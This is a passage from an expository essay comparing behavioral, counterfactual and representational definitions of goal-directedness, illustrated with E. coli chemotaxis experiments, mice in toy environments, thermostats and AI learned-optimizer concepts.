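Here *n* is the number of options, and the average covers what the system senses and does. For a series of decisions, MEG is the sum over all of them, and β-policies also take later utility into account. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and perfectly predicting a choice between two options gives log 2, about 0.69 nats.

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, and it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. Utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is log 2, which makes π_β pick the cheese with probability 0.8 as well. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so MEG is 0.19 nats. If the mouse always went to the cheese, MEG would be 0.69. Doubling every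 utility doesn't change MEG, because the best β is then half as large.

A random policy scores 0, and so does any policy that can't affect the utility. The maximum score is the sum of log *n* over all decisions, and a policy reaches it if it is the unique best or unique worst policy for the utility function.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the top right. The squares between the two corners are a cliff with a reward of −10, every other square gives −1, and wind sometimes blows the agent toward the cliff. MEG was 2.4 for a policy that acted at random 10 percent of the time and 0.2 for one that did so half the time. A separate test used optimal policies and varied the size of the goal from one square to four. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is generally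 weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. MEG fell from 37.8 for one square to 21.4 for two and 16.8 for three, then rose slightly to 18.9 for four.

The drop from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 for one that acts randomly a tenth of the time looks out of proportion. This is probably because MEG uses π_β to predict behavior. Under π_β, an agent makes minor mistakes often and disastrous ones rarely, whereas a random move is just as likely at the edge of a cliff as anywhere else.

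When an observer doesn't know which utility function to try, MacDermott and colleagues pick some variables the system might care about and search for the utility function over them that gives the highest score. In CliffWorld they searched with a small neural network, and the optimal policies scored between 32 and 36 no matter how large the goal region was. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behavior well.

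They also prove that this method favors nearby goals. If a system's choices affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its MEG for the nearer outcome is at least as high as for the distant one. For example, if tumbling affects a bacterium's growth only through the concentrations it swims into, its MEG for growth can't be higher than its MEG for those concentrations.

### A worked example for the bacterium

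The following example applies MEG to a bacterium, which MacDermott and colleagues didn't do, and its numbers are invented for illustration. A cell moves up or down a gradient of attractant along a line, and is equally likely to be heading either way when a step begins. During the step, it tumbles with probability 0.08 if heading up and 0.12 if heading down. Otherwise it runs, keeping its heading. After a tumble, it is equally likely to head either way. Utility is 1 if the cell is heading up after the step and 0 if it is heading down.

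For a cell heading up, running is worth 1 and tumbling is worth 0.5. For a cell heading down, running is worth 0 and tumbling is worth 0.5. The better choice is ahead by 0.5 either way, so π_β makes it with the same probability for both headings:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β/2))

The cell itself makes the better choice 92 percent of the time when heading up, by running, and 12 percent of the time when heading down, by tumbling. The average is 52 percent, so the best value of *q* is 0.52, with β at about 0.16. Then

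MEG = 0.52 log 0.52 + 0.48 log 0.48 + log 2 ≈ 0.0008 nats

out of a possible 0.693. A device description that simply lists the two tumble probabilities does far better. Its average log-probability is −0.279 for upward headings and −0.367 for downward ones, or −0.323 overall, which is 0.370 nats better than chance.

The goal does so badly because it predicts tumbles in 48 percent of upward steps and 52 percent of downward steps. It correctly makes tumbles more common on downward steps, but it makes them about five times too common overall. Most of the device description's advantage comes from getting the overall tumble rate right. A constant tumble probability of 0.10 gains 0.368 nats, and the cell's response to its heading adds only about 0.0022 nats.

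A different utility function closes the gap. Suppose the cell also values running for its own sake, by an amount *c*. To match the two tumble probabilities exactly, *c* and β have to satisfy

β(c + 0.5) = log(0.92 / 0.08) ≈ 2.442

β(c − 0.5) = log(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 1.992

Subtracting one equation from the other gives β as about 0.450, which makes *c* about 4.9. The goal description therefore fits exactly if running is worth about 4.9 times as much as heading up.

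| Description | Tumble probability, heading up | Tumble probability, heading down | Gain over chance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Goal: head up | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.0008 |
| Constant tumble rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.368 |
| Goal: head up and keep running | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.370 |
| Device description | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.370 |

The perfect fit is unremarkable, because two adjustable numbers, β and *c*, can match almost any pair of tumble probabilities. The bacterium may therefore score near zero or as well as the device description, depending on which variables and utility functions the observer allows.

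MacDermott and colleagues recognize that, with flexible enough utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions, so they suggest using variables that exclude those actions. This would rule out the preference for running. But a tumbling cell makes no progress for a tenth of a second, so a preference against tumbling isn't absurd. The preference is odd because it is so large that running matters far more than the gradient.

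Nakamura and Kobayashi (2021), in *Optimal sensing and control of run-and-tumble chemotaxis*, found a more natural way to include such a penalty. Their model cell's goal is to get as far up the gradient as it can, with early progress counting more than late progress, and it is penalized for departing from a constant tumble rate. Tumbling at that constant rate carries no penalty, so the goal only has to explain the departures. In the example above, a baseline tumble probability of 0.10 and the goal of moving up the gradient predict probabilities of about 0.082 and 0.122. These predictions capture about 99 percent of the 0.0022 nats that depend on heading.

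Nakamura and Kobayashi derived the best policy for a cell with noisy senses. The cell should keep updating the probability that it is heading down the gradient, and tumble more as that probability rises. The equations for this policy have the same form as the standard model of the receptors and their methylation, which raises the further question of whether the cell's internal states are beliefs. After fitting three constants, they also reproduced the measured relation between kinase activity and the speed of methylation, including its steep change near full activity.

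This is better evidence for a goal description than the exact fit in the table, because the goal concerned only swimming and the curve describes enzymes. But the fit implies a baseline of one tumble about every 43 seconds, while the cells Berg described tumbled about once a second. Nakamura and Kobayashi also note that they can't yet compare their model directly with measurements of the motor.

### What else changes the score

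A cell with the opposite response, as reversed receptors might produce, would tumble with probability 0.12 going up and 0.08 going down. It would make the better choice 48 percent of the time, and its MEG would again be 0.0008, with a β of −0.16. The measure doesn't distinguish pursuit from avoidance, because both are equally far from chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention this in a footnote and offer a signed version, which is negative for any policy that does worse than random choice. Random choice leaves the cell heading up half the time. The normal cell's choices leave it heading up 51 percent of the time, for a score of +0.0008, and the opposite cell's leave it heading up 49 percent of the time, for a score of −0.0008.

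*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different scale, on which random performance scores 0, full use of a system's capabilities scores 1, and worse-than-random performance scores below 0. A cell that always ran when heading up and always tumbled when heading down would head up 75 percent of the time. If 75 percent is the most a cell can achieve, the normal cell scores (0.51 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50), or 0.04, and the opposite cell scores −0.04. A real cell can't tell its heading that reliably. If the best it could manage were 55 percent, the same behavior would score 0.2, so this measure requires a separate estimate of the cell's capabilities.

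MEG also depends on the length of a step. Halving the step lowers the tumble probabilities to about 0.04 and 0.06, and MEG to 0.0002 per step. The same stretch of swimming then has twice as many steps, so its total MEG is 0.0004 instead of 0.0008. Observing the swimming in shorter steps therefore gives less evidence of a goal, because a policy that tumbles in half of all steps becomes less realistic. Measured against a constant tumble rate, the contribution of heading hardly changes, falling from 0.0022 to 0.0021 nats over the same stretch.

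Even with the step length and the cell's policy fixed, the score depends on which situations the observer samples. Upward runs last longer, so a cell that has been swimming for a while is heading up about 60 percent of the time. In that case, it makes the better choice in 60 percent of steps and its MEG is 0.020 per step, about 25 times higher than before. An observer who saw only upward headings would get 0.41, while one who saw only downward headings would get 0.33, or −0.33 in the signed version, and would conclude that the cell was avoiding the attractant.

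MacDermott and colleagues describe the general problem that a small difference between two policies can lead them into different situations and give them very different scores. They suggest that changing a system's surroundings to see whether a goal still predicts its behavior could help separate true goals from coincidences.

The evidence also grows with time. With headings equally likely, the goal of heading up takes about 3,700 steps to reach odds of 20 to 1 against random choice. After about 240 steps, the cell's total passes the 0.19 nats from the mouse's single decision, though few people would call the cell more goal-directed than the mouse. Dividing by the maximum removes the effect of time, and gives about 28 percent for the mouse and 0.1 percent for the cell. The device description gains 0.37 nats on the goal with every step, so after ten steps it is ahead by about 40 to 1.

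### Attributing beliefs along with goals

MEG calculates utility in the system's real surroundings. In the glutamate experiment, the concentration rose whatever the cells did, so their MEG for reaching more glutamate was zero, even though they behaved as if they were climbing a gradient. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the similar case of a mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese. All routes are equally good, so MEG can't distinguish the search from random wandering.

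Rajcic and Søgaard, who conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, think MEG's definition is too permissive because the highest possible score in the empty maze is zero, so every mouse there counts as maximally goal-directed. Their objection seems mistaken, since a score of zero doesn't attribute a goal to any mouse. The problem is that MEG fails to detect a real search for something that isn't there.

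A stronger objection to MEG concerns settings with several agents. MEG treats everything except the system being measured as surroundings that make no decisions. If two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for one depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Bacteria that eat the attractant raise a milder form of the problem, since each cell changes the gradient for the others.

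Dennett could deal with the empty maze by attributing a false belief to the mouse. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) do this mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They attribute to a system both a goal and an imagined environment, which responds to the system's outputs and at each moment either produces a success or doesn't. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would be more likely than the system's to produce at least one success in that environment. The imagined environment doesn't have to match the real one, so an observer could explain the glutamate experiment by imagining a source that the cells were approaching. The cells' policy would still have to be the best possible in that environment, or the best for a system with their limitations.

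The system may be unable to detect success, so it can be rational to keep trying after succeeding. *E. coli* keeps running and tumbling when it reaches the source, but under this definition, reaching the source could still be its goal.

The goal also affects which beliefs an observer can attribute to an agent. Suppose an agent's first move either succeeds and leads to situation X, or fails and leads to situation Y, and the agent can't tell which. One action would bring success in X and a different one in Y. Even if X is nine times as likely, the agent should choose the action for Y, because in X it has already succeeded and a second success is worth nothing. It should act as if it had failed so far. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the attributed beliefs by applying Bayes' rule and assuming no success yet, unless limits such as a shortage of memory prevent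 it.

This framework is too broad. Every system has at least one permissible goal, because all policies are equally good in an imagined environment where success is impossible. A stricter test would require the system's policy to be better than every other policy. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that without limits on memory or other resources, the policies that pass this test are exactly the deterministic ones. For any deterministic policy, one can imagine an environment in which a single departure from it makes success impossible. A random policy fails the test because it is a mixture of other policies and its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well.

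By this test, a thermostat that follows a fixed rule has a goal that fully specifies its behavior, but *E. coli*, which tumbles at random, doesn't. Few people would want to distinguish them this way. Orseau and colleagues tried to separate agents from non-agents by behavior alone, but McGregor and colleagues doubt that this is possible.

A system with little memory can be an exception. In a well-known puzzle, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. A driver who always turns off takes the wrong exit, and one who never turns off misses both. If the driver turns off with probability *p* at each exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest when *p* is one half, so the only best policy is random. *E. coli* remembers only a few seconds and can't choose its direction after a tumble. Its random tumbling might also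 be the best policy within those limits, but the theorem doesn't settle that.

McGregor and colleagues say their framework still lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, a way to tell which of the permissible goals are useful for prediction. They suspect the answer lies in limits like the driver's.

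## The counterfactual view: a system with a goal would change its policy if its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. It contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximize profit with a rock that blocks a water pipe. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would charge a different price. The rock may be exactly the right size to block the pipe, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

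The rock is a problem for definitions that consider only what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues think that Orseau and colleagues' method, which compares describing a system by a goal with describing it as a device, could wrongly classify the rock as an agent because it does its supposed job perfectly. They also point out that this method is of little use when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because describing such a simple policy by a goal is no shorter than describing it directly. The counterfactual test still applies in that case, because even a simple policy can change.

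### Two kinds of intervention

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse can't see or smell it before choosing. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. The table shows how this chance changes with the probabilities for the ice and the cheese.

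| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Suppose a mouse goes right to get cheese. If it wants the cheese, it should switch to the left if the cheese is usually there instead, or if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the side it didn't choose. If both changes happen, it should still go right.

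An experimenter can intervene on this set-up in two ways. An object-level intervention fixes what happens on one occasion, for example by picking up the mouse after it has chosen and putting it down on the left. The mouse has no warning, so it can't adapt its policy. A mechanism intervention changes how one thing depends on another, for example by changing the chance that the mouse slips, and keeps the change in place over many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. Only a mechanism intervention can show whether the policy depends on the effects of the mouse's choices.

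### How the algorithm finds decisions and utilities

Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for finding agents by experiment. The experimenter lists the variables and the mechanism behind each one. For the mouse, these include its policy, the ice and the placement of the cheese. For every pair, the experimenter varies one member, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the other changes. The mouse's policy changes in response to both the ice and the cheese.

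A further test of what the mouse is after cuts a variable off from everything downstream of it. If the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it lands, it has no reason to care about the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no downstream effects in this model, and the mouse responds to it for its own sake, so the procedure labels it a utility.

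The other test removes the effect of the mouse's choice. If the mouse lands on a random side whatever it chooses, moving the cheese should no longer change its policy. If the policy still changed, something other than the consequences of choosing would have to be the cause. A variable counts as a decision only if it passes this test.

The paper proves that the procedure correctly identifies decisions and utilities under strong assumptions that no real mouse meets exactly. Agents must always choose the best available policy, never switch between equally good policies without a reason, and be able to find out about every intervention. The experimenter must also be able to impose any fixed relation between the variables.

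### Thermostats and frozen policies

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, applies a similar test to a thermostat by connecting it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room even colder. Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater that has started cooling the room, and conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent because it keeps the same policy. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

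Reinforcement learning adjusts an AI system's policy to earn more reward. On the counterfactual view, this training process counts as an agent, because it would produce a different policy if actions in the training environment had different effects. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, the system generally doesn't count as an agent, because its policy would stay the same even if its actions stopped working.

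Doing well after every such change is a much higher standard. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about systems that are given information about each change in advance and always respond with a nearly optimal policy. An observer who knows such a system's objective can use its choices to infer an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment relevant to that objective.

In an invented example, drug A cures 90 percent of patients with a certain gene, and drug B cures 60 percent of patients without it. Neither drug cures anyone else. If a share α of patients have the gene, A cures more patients than B when 0.9α > 0.6(1 − α), or α > 0.4. An observer who varies α and sees a program switch drugs at 0.4 can infer that the program treats A as 1.5 times as effective for patients with the gene as B is for patients without it.

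The theorem doesn't establish whether anything inside the system represents this model. It also assumes that a decision doesn't alter the surroundings that determine its success, so it doesn't cover a swimming cell, which changes the concentration around it by moving. *Discovering Agents* uses a less demanding definition, under which a single change of policy can be enough if it happens because the effects of the system's actions changed.

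### Changing what swimming does

The simplest intervention on *E. coli* is to move the source of attractant. Runs toward the new position then last longer because they meet rising concentrations, and the cells gather there, but their policy is the same as before. Similarly, a mouse that can smell the cheese before choosing where to go can follow the policy "go toward the smell" wherever the cheese is. Moving the cheese therefore can't show whether the mouse would revise its policy if it needed to.

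Making the ice more slippery is a better test of this mouse. If it usually landed on the wrong side, it would have to start choosing the side away from the smell. For an equivalent test of *E. coli*, imagine an experimenter who watches one cell and controls the concentration around it. After each rise, the experimenter lowers the concentration if the cell keeps running and raises it further if the cell tumbles. With enough practice, a cell whose goal was a high concentration would start to tumble when the concentration rose.

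The known mechanism of chemotaxis implies that *E. coli* wouldn't change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rise in attractant lengthens the run regardless of how earlier runs turned out. The cell briefly remembers past concentrations, but not whether it was running or tumbling at the time, so it couldn't learn to tumble instead if tumbling worked better.

The glutamate experiment wasn't this kind of test, because every policy was equally good. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent doesn't switch policies without a reason, so the cells' unchanged behavior doesn't count against their having a goal. To test whether they have one, an experimenter would have to make another policy better than their current one.

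An experimenter could also make the attractant a sign of harm by adding a poison that the receptors can't detect wherever there is aspartate. No known part of the signaling pathway would let the damage reverse the cell's response to aspartate. A cell that kept swimming into the poison would fail the test for having survival or growth as a goal. It could still have the goal of reaching aspartate, because running up the gradient would work just as well for that with the poison present.

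### Why sensory adaptation keeps the same direction

Sensory adaptation does change how a cell responds during its lifetime, so it might look like the missing policy change. It resets the cell's sensitivity, but it doesn't turn attraction into repulsion. This follows from the formula for kinase activity by Yue and colleagues. For a small change in the concentration of MeAsp, with methylation held constant, kinase activity changes at the rate

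da/dL = −5.9 × a(1 − a) × [1/(L + 0.0182) − 1/(L + 3)]

The part in square brackets is positive at every concentration, and a(1 − a) is positive whenever *a* is between 0 and 1, so the whole expression is negative. Adding MeAsp therefore lowers kinase activity and reduces tumbling, however many methyl groups the receptors carry.

Methylation affects only the size of the response, through *a*(1 − *a*), which is largest when *a* is 0.5. Just after the concentration suddenly doubles from 0.100 mM, *a* and *a*(1 − *a*) are both about 0.03, so the cell barely responds to further changes. Once methylation has brought *a* back to 0.5, *a*(1 − *a*) is 0.25, and the cell responds about eight times as strongly in the same direction as before.

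The response to temperature is an exception. *E. coli* normally swims toward warmth, but *Mechanism of bidirectional thermotaxis in Escherichia coli* reports that this response reverses at intermediate temperatures after cells adapt to plenty of an attractant that only one of the main receptors detects. Cells then gather at an intermediate temperature from both warmer and colder areas. So a cell can reverse a response within its lifetime, but the reversal is already part of its policy, since it depends on the attractant the cell has sensed and not on where swimming toward warmth has taken it.

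### Cells with reversed receptors

Mutations can permanently reverse the response to an attractant. In *Inverted signaling by bacterial chemotaxis receptors*, Bi, Jin and Sourjik (2018) changed the length of a membrane-spanning segment of Tar, the receptor with which *E. coli* detects aspartate and MeAsp. MeAsp remained an attractant when the segment was one amino acid longer or shorter, but became a repellent when it was two or three longer. Adding either two isoleucines or two alanines reversed the response, but replacing two existing amino acids with isoleucines did not. The length of the segment therefore seems to matter more than its exact composition.

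Kinase activity was measured with fluorescent labels on CheY and on CheZ, the enzyme that removes phosphate from CheY. The two proteins bind to each other when CheY carries phosphate, which changes the light from the labels. Adding MeAsp lowered kinase activity in cells with normal Tar and raised it in cells whose Tar had two extra amino acids. The altered cells needed about 240 times as much MeAsp to reach half of their full response. Their response was still reversed when they lacked both CheR and CheB, which confirms that methylation doesn't set the direction.

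Bi and colleagues then observed swimming cells in a narrow channel with a source of MeAsp at one end. Cells with normal Tar drifted up the gradient, while cells with the altered receptor drifted down it and out of the channel.

This experiment changed the cells' policy but not the effects of their actions. A run toward the source still brought an altered cell to more MeAsp. The counterfactual test requires changing the effects and then checking whether the policy changes, so this experiment bears on the definition only indirectly. It does show cells moving steadily away from what normally attracts them without correcting their course.

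Even that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the alteration is in the receptor, so everything further along the pathway receives a reversed signal. Kinase activity falls when an altered cell swims away from MeAsp, as it does when a normal cell swims toward it. If some later part of the pathway monitored the cell's progress, it would receive the signal that normally indicates success. Sensory adaptation wouldn't reveal the mistake either, since CheB lowers kinase activity after a repellent raises it, as *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains. MeAsp also isn't food, so the cells lost no nutrition by leaving it.

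In the bacterium *Comamonas testosteroni*, replacing a single amino acid in a receptor turns malate from a repellent into an attractant. In *Attractant and repellent induce opposing changes in the four-helix bundle ligand-binding domain*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a receptor that makes the cells swim away from malate. On their scale, values below 0.48 indicate a repellent and values above 0.52 an attractant. Malate scored 0.39 with the normal receptor and 0.65 when alanine replaced one threonine. It binds in the same pocket of the receptor as citrate, which is an attractant. Guo and colleagues also joined the outer part of this receptor to the inner part of Tar, and *E. coli* with the combined receptor swam away from malate too. They cite a similar case in which a single replacement in one of *E. coli*'s own receptors reversed the response to leucine.

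These reversals show that the physical difference between pursuit and avoidance can be small. Tar has 553 amino acids, and adding two is enough to make cells move in the opposite direction.

### Lineages that change their policy

A single *E. coli* cell apparently fails the test, just as a thermostat does. Considering the thermostat together with its designers changed the result. Natural selection produced *E. coli*, and biologists can repeat a small part of that process in the laboratory to see whether a lineage changes its policy when swimming has different effects.

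*Optimal chemotactic navigation in disordered landscapes* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match to the definition. The experimenters grew *E. coli* on plates of soft agar, a gel that temporarily traps swimming cells. As the cells use up nutrients, they create a gradient that leads outward, and the colony spreads. Every 24 hours, the experimenters moved cells from the leading edge to a new plate. They did this 40 times, over about 500 generations, with two densities of agar.

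A running cell gets stuck sooner in denser agar, so running has different effects there. The populations in denser agar evolved shorter runs than those in softer agar. Bai and colleagues measured the runs in liquid, where no gel could interrupt them, so the difference was in the cells' policy and not just in their surroundings.

Their model suggests why short runs help. Suppose a cell's runs would last τf seconds on average without traps, and a running cell gets stuck after τt seconds on average. The cell lengthens its upward runs by some percentage, but traps cut runs short in every direction, so only a fraction τt/(τf + τt) of that bias remains. If cells get stuck after 0.2 seconds on average, runs of one second keep about 17 percent of the bias and runs of half a second keep about 29 percent. Longer runs still let a cell explore more widely, so the best length is a compromise between exploring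 and keeping the bias.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the populations diverged. In its assessment, the journal judged the case for such a trade-off incomplete. Bai and colleagues also tested a strain whose run length they could adjust with a chemical. In the text they report that the optimal run length was shorter in denser agar, but in one figure caption they report that it was shorter in softer agar.

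Even if we include the creation process, the rock doesn't count as having a goal. Suppose a stream carries stones of all sizes into a pipe until one sticks. A wider pipe will end up with a bigger stone. We can cut off the choice of stone from its effects by adding a bypass that keeps the water flowing at the same rate whether or not the pipe is blocked. The stone that sticks will still match the width of the pipe, so its size doesn't depend on what it does to the flow.

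Selection for spreading depends on what swimming achieves. In *Environment determines evolutionary trajectory in a constrained phenotypic space*, Fraebel, Mickalide and colleagues (2017) repeatedly selected *E. coli* from the edge of colonies in nutrient-rich soft agar. After five rounds, or 50 to 60 generations, the colonies spread nearly 50 percent faster. The experimenters also grew the original strain for about 200 generations in well-mixed liquid, where swimming hardly affects what a cell gets to eat. On agar, these cells formed colonies that spread only 3.5 percent faster than the original strain's.

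The same comparison was less clear with a single scarce sugar. Colonies spread about three times as fast after ten rounds on agar, but growth in liquid alone doubled their speed, probably because cells that divide faster also spread faster. *Phenotypic plasticity as an adaptation to a functional trade-off* describes a similar experiment, in which selection for both chemotaxis and growth improved chemotaxis first, while control populations without chemotaxis evolved faster growth.

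Fraebel and colleagues also found that the same strain evolved in opposite directions under the two nutrient supplies. With plenty of nutrients, the cells evolved to swim about 50 percent faster and grow about 10 percent more slowly. With the scarce sugar, they evolved to swim about half as fast and grow three times as fast. But swimming speed is arguably an ability, not part of a policy. Tumbling is part of the policy, and it became more frequent in both cases. These results therefore show that selection depends on the surroundings, but they are weaker evidence of a policy change than the different run lengths found by Bai and colleagues.

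None of these populations reversed its response to an attractant. Bi and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, which used a large collection of Tar receptors with five neighboring amino acids randomized. They let cells carrying these receptors spread in a gradient of MeAsp and kept the ones that traveled farthest from the source. Cells now reached the next plate by swimming down the gradient, and the selection produced three receptors that made MeAsp a repellent. The process was very artificial, since the experimenters supplied both the variation and the reward, but it did change the policy in the direction the new reward favored.

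Selection can't make every useful change, at least in the short run. In *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025) deleted chemotaxis genes and then put the damaged strains through 30 rounds of selection for spreading. Strains without CheR, which can't add methyl groups to their receptors, recovered up to about half of normal spreading by climbing gradients in a new way that doesn't rely on short-term sensory adaptation. Strains missing CheA, CheY, all receptors, or both CheR and CheB didn't recover.

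Deleting a gene damages the policy but doesn't change the effects of swimming, so this recovery is closer to persistence in the behavioral view's sense than to a counterfactual test. It also shows that a lineage can do something a cell may not be able to do, since a cell without CheR has no known way to repair its chemotaxis, but some of its descendants can acquire a substitute.

### Does the answer depend on the boundary?

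The counterfactual condition doesn't separate the thermostat from the bacterium, a possibility left open in the discussion of the behavioral view. Each fails the condition when considered alone and passes when the system includes the process that created it. One could therefore object that the definition lets us choose the answer by choosing where to draw the system's boundary.

Kenton and colleagues accept that it matters which variables a model includes. They give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which a manufacturer then builds. In a model that includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint counts as a decision and accuracy as the utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out accuracy instead, the thermometer becomes the utility, as though the designer wanted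 a thermometer for its own sake.

Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed the model is. The paper describes an AI system with one part that estimates how much reward each action will bring and another that uses these estimates to choose actions. In a detailed model, these parts are two agents with different utilities, while in a coarser model the whole system is one agent.

Some of this variation is harmless, because whether a cell changes its policy and whether its lineage does are separate questions, and experiments can answer both. It would be a mistake to infer one answer from the other. A thermometer and its designer pass the test as a combined system, but few people would say that the thermometer has the goal of being accurate. Similarly, if a lineage passes, it doesn't follow that each of its cells has a goal, and whose goal it would be is a further question.

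The boundary in time is harder to set, because one could argue that even the mouse never changes its policy. On this view, it always follows a single learning rule, which leads it right after some experiences and left after others. The same reasoning makes methylation part of *E. coli*'s policy, and applies to language models that learn within a conversation.

Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the mouse's life into trials. The policy covers one trial, and the mouse can revise it between trials. But someone could equally divide a bacterium's life into trials of a few seconds, and methylation would then change its policy from one trial to the next.

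The mouse and the bacterium still differ when their actions don't affect where they end up. If the mouse lands on a random side whatever it chooses, moving the cheese gives it no reason to revise its choice. If an experimenter sticks a bacterium to glass so that it can't swim, its methylation level still follows the concentration of attractant. This adjustment doesn't depend on what swimming achieves, however one divides up the bacterium's life.

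## The representational view: a goal must be encoded inside and used to choose actions

Imagine two robots that deliver mail from a lobby to an office by the shortest route. One has a table listing which turn to take at each junction. The other has a map with the office marked, and at each junction it works out which turn leads there soonest. On an ordinary day, nobody could tell them apart by watching. Then a builder closes a corridor, and both robots detect the barrier. The robot with the map marks the corridor as closed and takes another route, while the robot with the table keeps turning toward the barrier.

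On the representational view, only the robot with the map has the goal of reaching the office, because only that robot represents the goal explicitly, as a mark on its map that it uses to choose its turns. An experimenter could close corridors to discover the difference, as the counterfactual view would suggest, but someone who examined the robots' memories could predict it without closing any. This is useful when new conditions are dangerous or too numerous to try.

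### Internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to AI. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. The paper also excludes most organisms, such as plants, because they follow rules of thumb that evolution selected.

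A system's behavior can leave its objective unclear. Suppose programmers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would show which. An observer can always infer some objective from behavior, even for a brick, by scoring whatever it does as 1 and everything else as 0. Hubinger and colleagues consider such an objective useless. They expect the objective that a system uses in its own search to better predict its behavior in new conditions, because the system computes its actions from that objective.

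*E. coli* seems to fail this test, since it doesn't compare running with tumbling before it does one of them. But it comes closer to passing than a bottle cap does. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible settings of a network's parameters. A crude learning algorithm could change the parameters in a random direction, continue for as long as the score improved, and then pick a new random direction. *E. coli* does nearly the same thing with its position in the water. The main difference is that the bacterium searches in the water itself, by swimming in each direction, and nothing inside it predicts the result.

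It isn't obvious that this difference should decide whether something has a goal. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

### What makes an internal state a representation?

The robot's map clearly represents the building, because engineers made it for that purpose. For a molecule in a cell, we need another standard, and the philosopher Tyler Burge sets a high one. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge distinguishes perception from the "mere" registration of information, and considers this a real division in nature that the science of perception has discovered. For Burge, a sensory state represents something only if it involves a perceptual constancy, the ability to detect the same property of an object under varying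 stimulation. A white wall, for example, looks white at noon and at dusk, although it reflects far less light at dusk.

A constancy separates the properties of an object from the conditions under which someone perceives it, and *E. coli* apparently can't do this. In the glutamate experiment, it responded to a rise throughout the water just as it does to a rise caused by its own swimming. Its sensory adaptation does look a little like a constancy, because the cell responds about equally to a 10 percent rise at low and at high concentrations. But Burge would also say that we can explain the bacterium's behavior by what its receptors bind and what happens next, so calling any of these states a representation adds nothing to the explanation.

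The philosopher Kim Sterelny offers a more gradual account, which Spurrett (2015) summarizes and criticizes in *The Natural History of Desire*. The account starts with detection systems, which link one cue to one response. A cockroach, for example, runs when tiny hairs on its rear detect a gust of air. Detection systems need few resources but are easy to fool. Fireflies find mates by approaching a certain pattern of flashes, and some predators produce the same pattern to catch them.

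Sterelny describes two ways to improve on a detection system. Robust tracking combines several cues, as when a reed warbler uses an egg's size, color, shape and time of appearance to judge whether a cuckoo laid it. With response breadth, the same information can lead to different actions, so an animal that has noticed a predator may flee, approach or stay alert. A state with both features, which Sterelny calls a decoupled representation, tracks something in the world without being tied to one behavior.

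*E. coli* has a little robust tracking, because several kinds of receptors control the same kinase. It has almost no response breadth, since this pathway affects its swimming only by changing how often it tumbles. It is also as easy to fool as a firefly, because experimenters can attract it with MeAsp, which it can't use as food.

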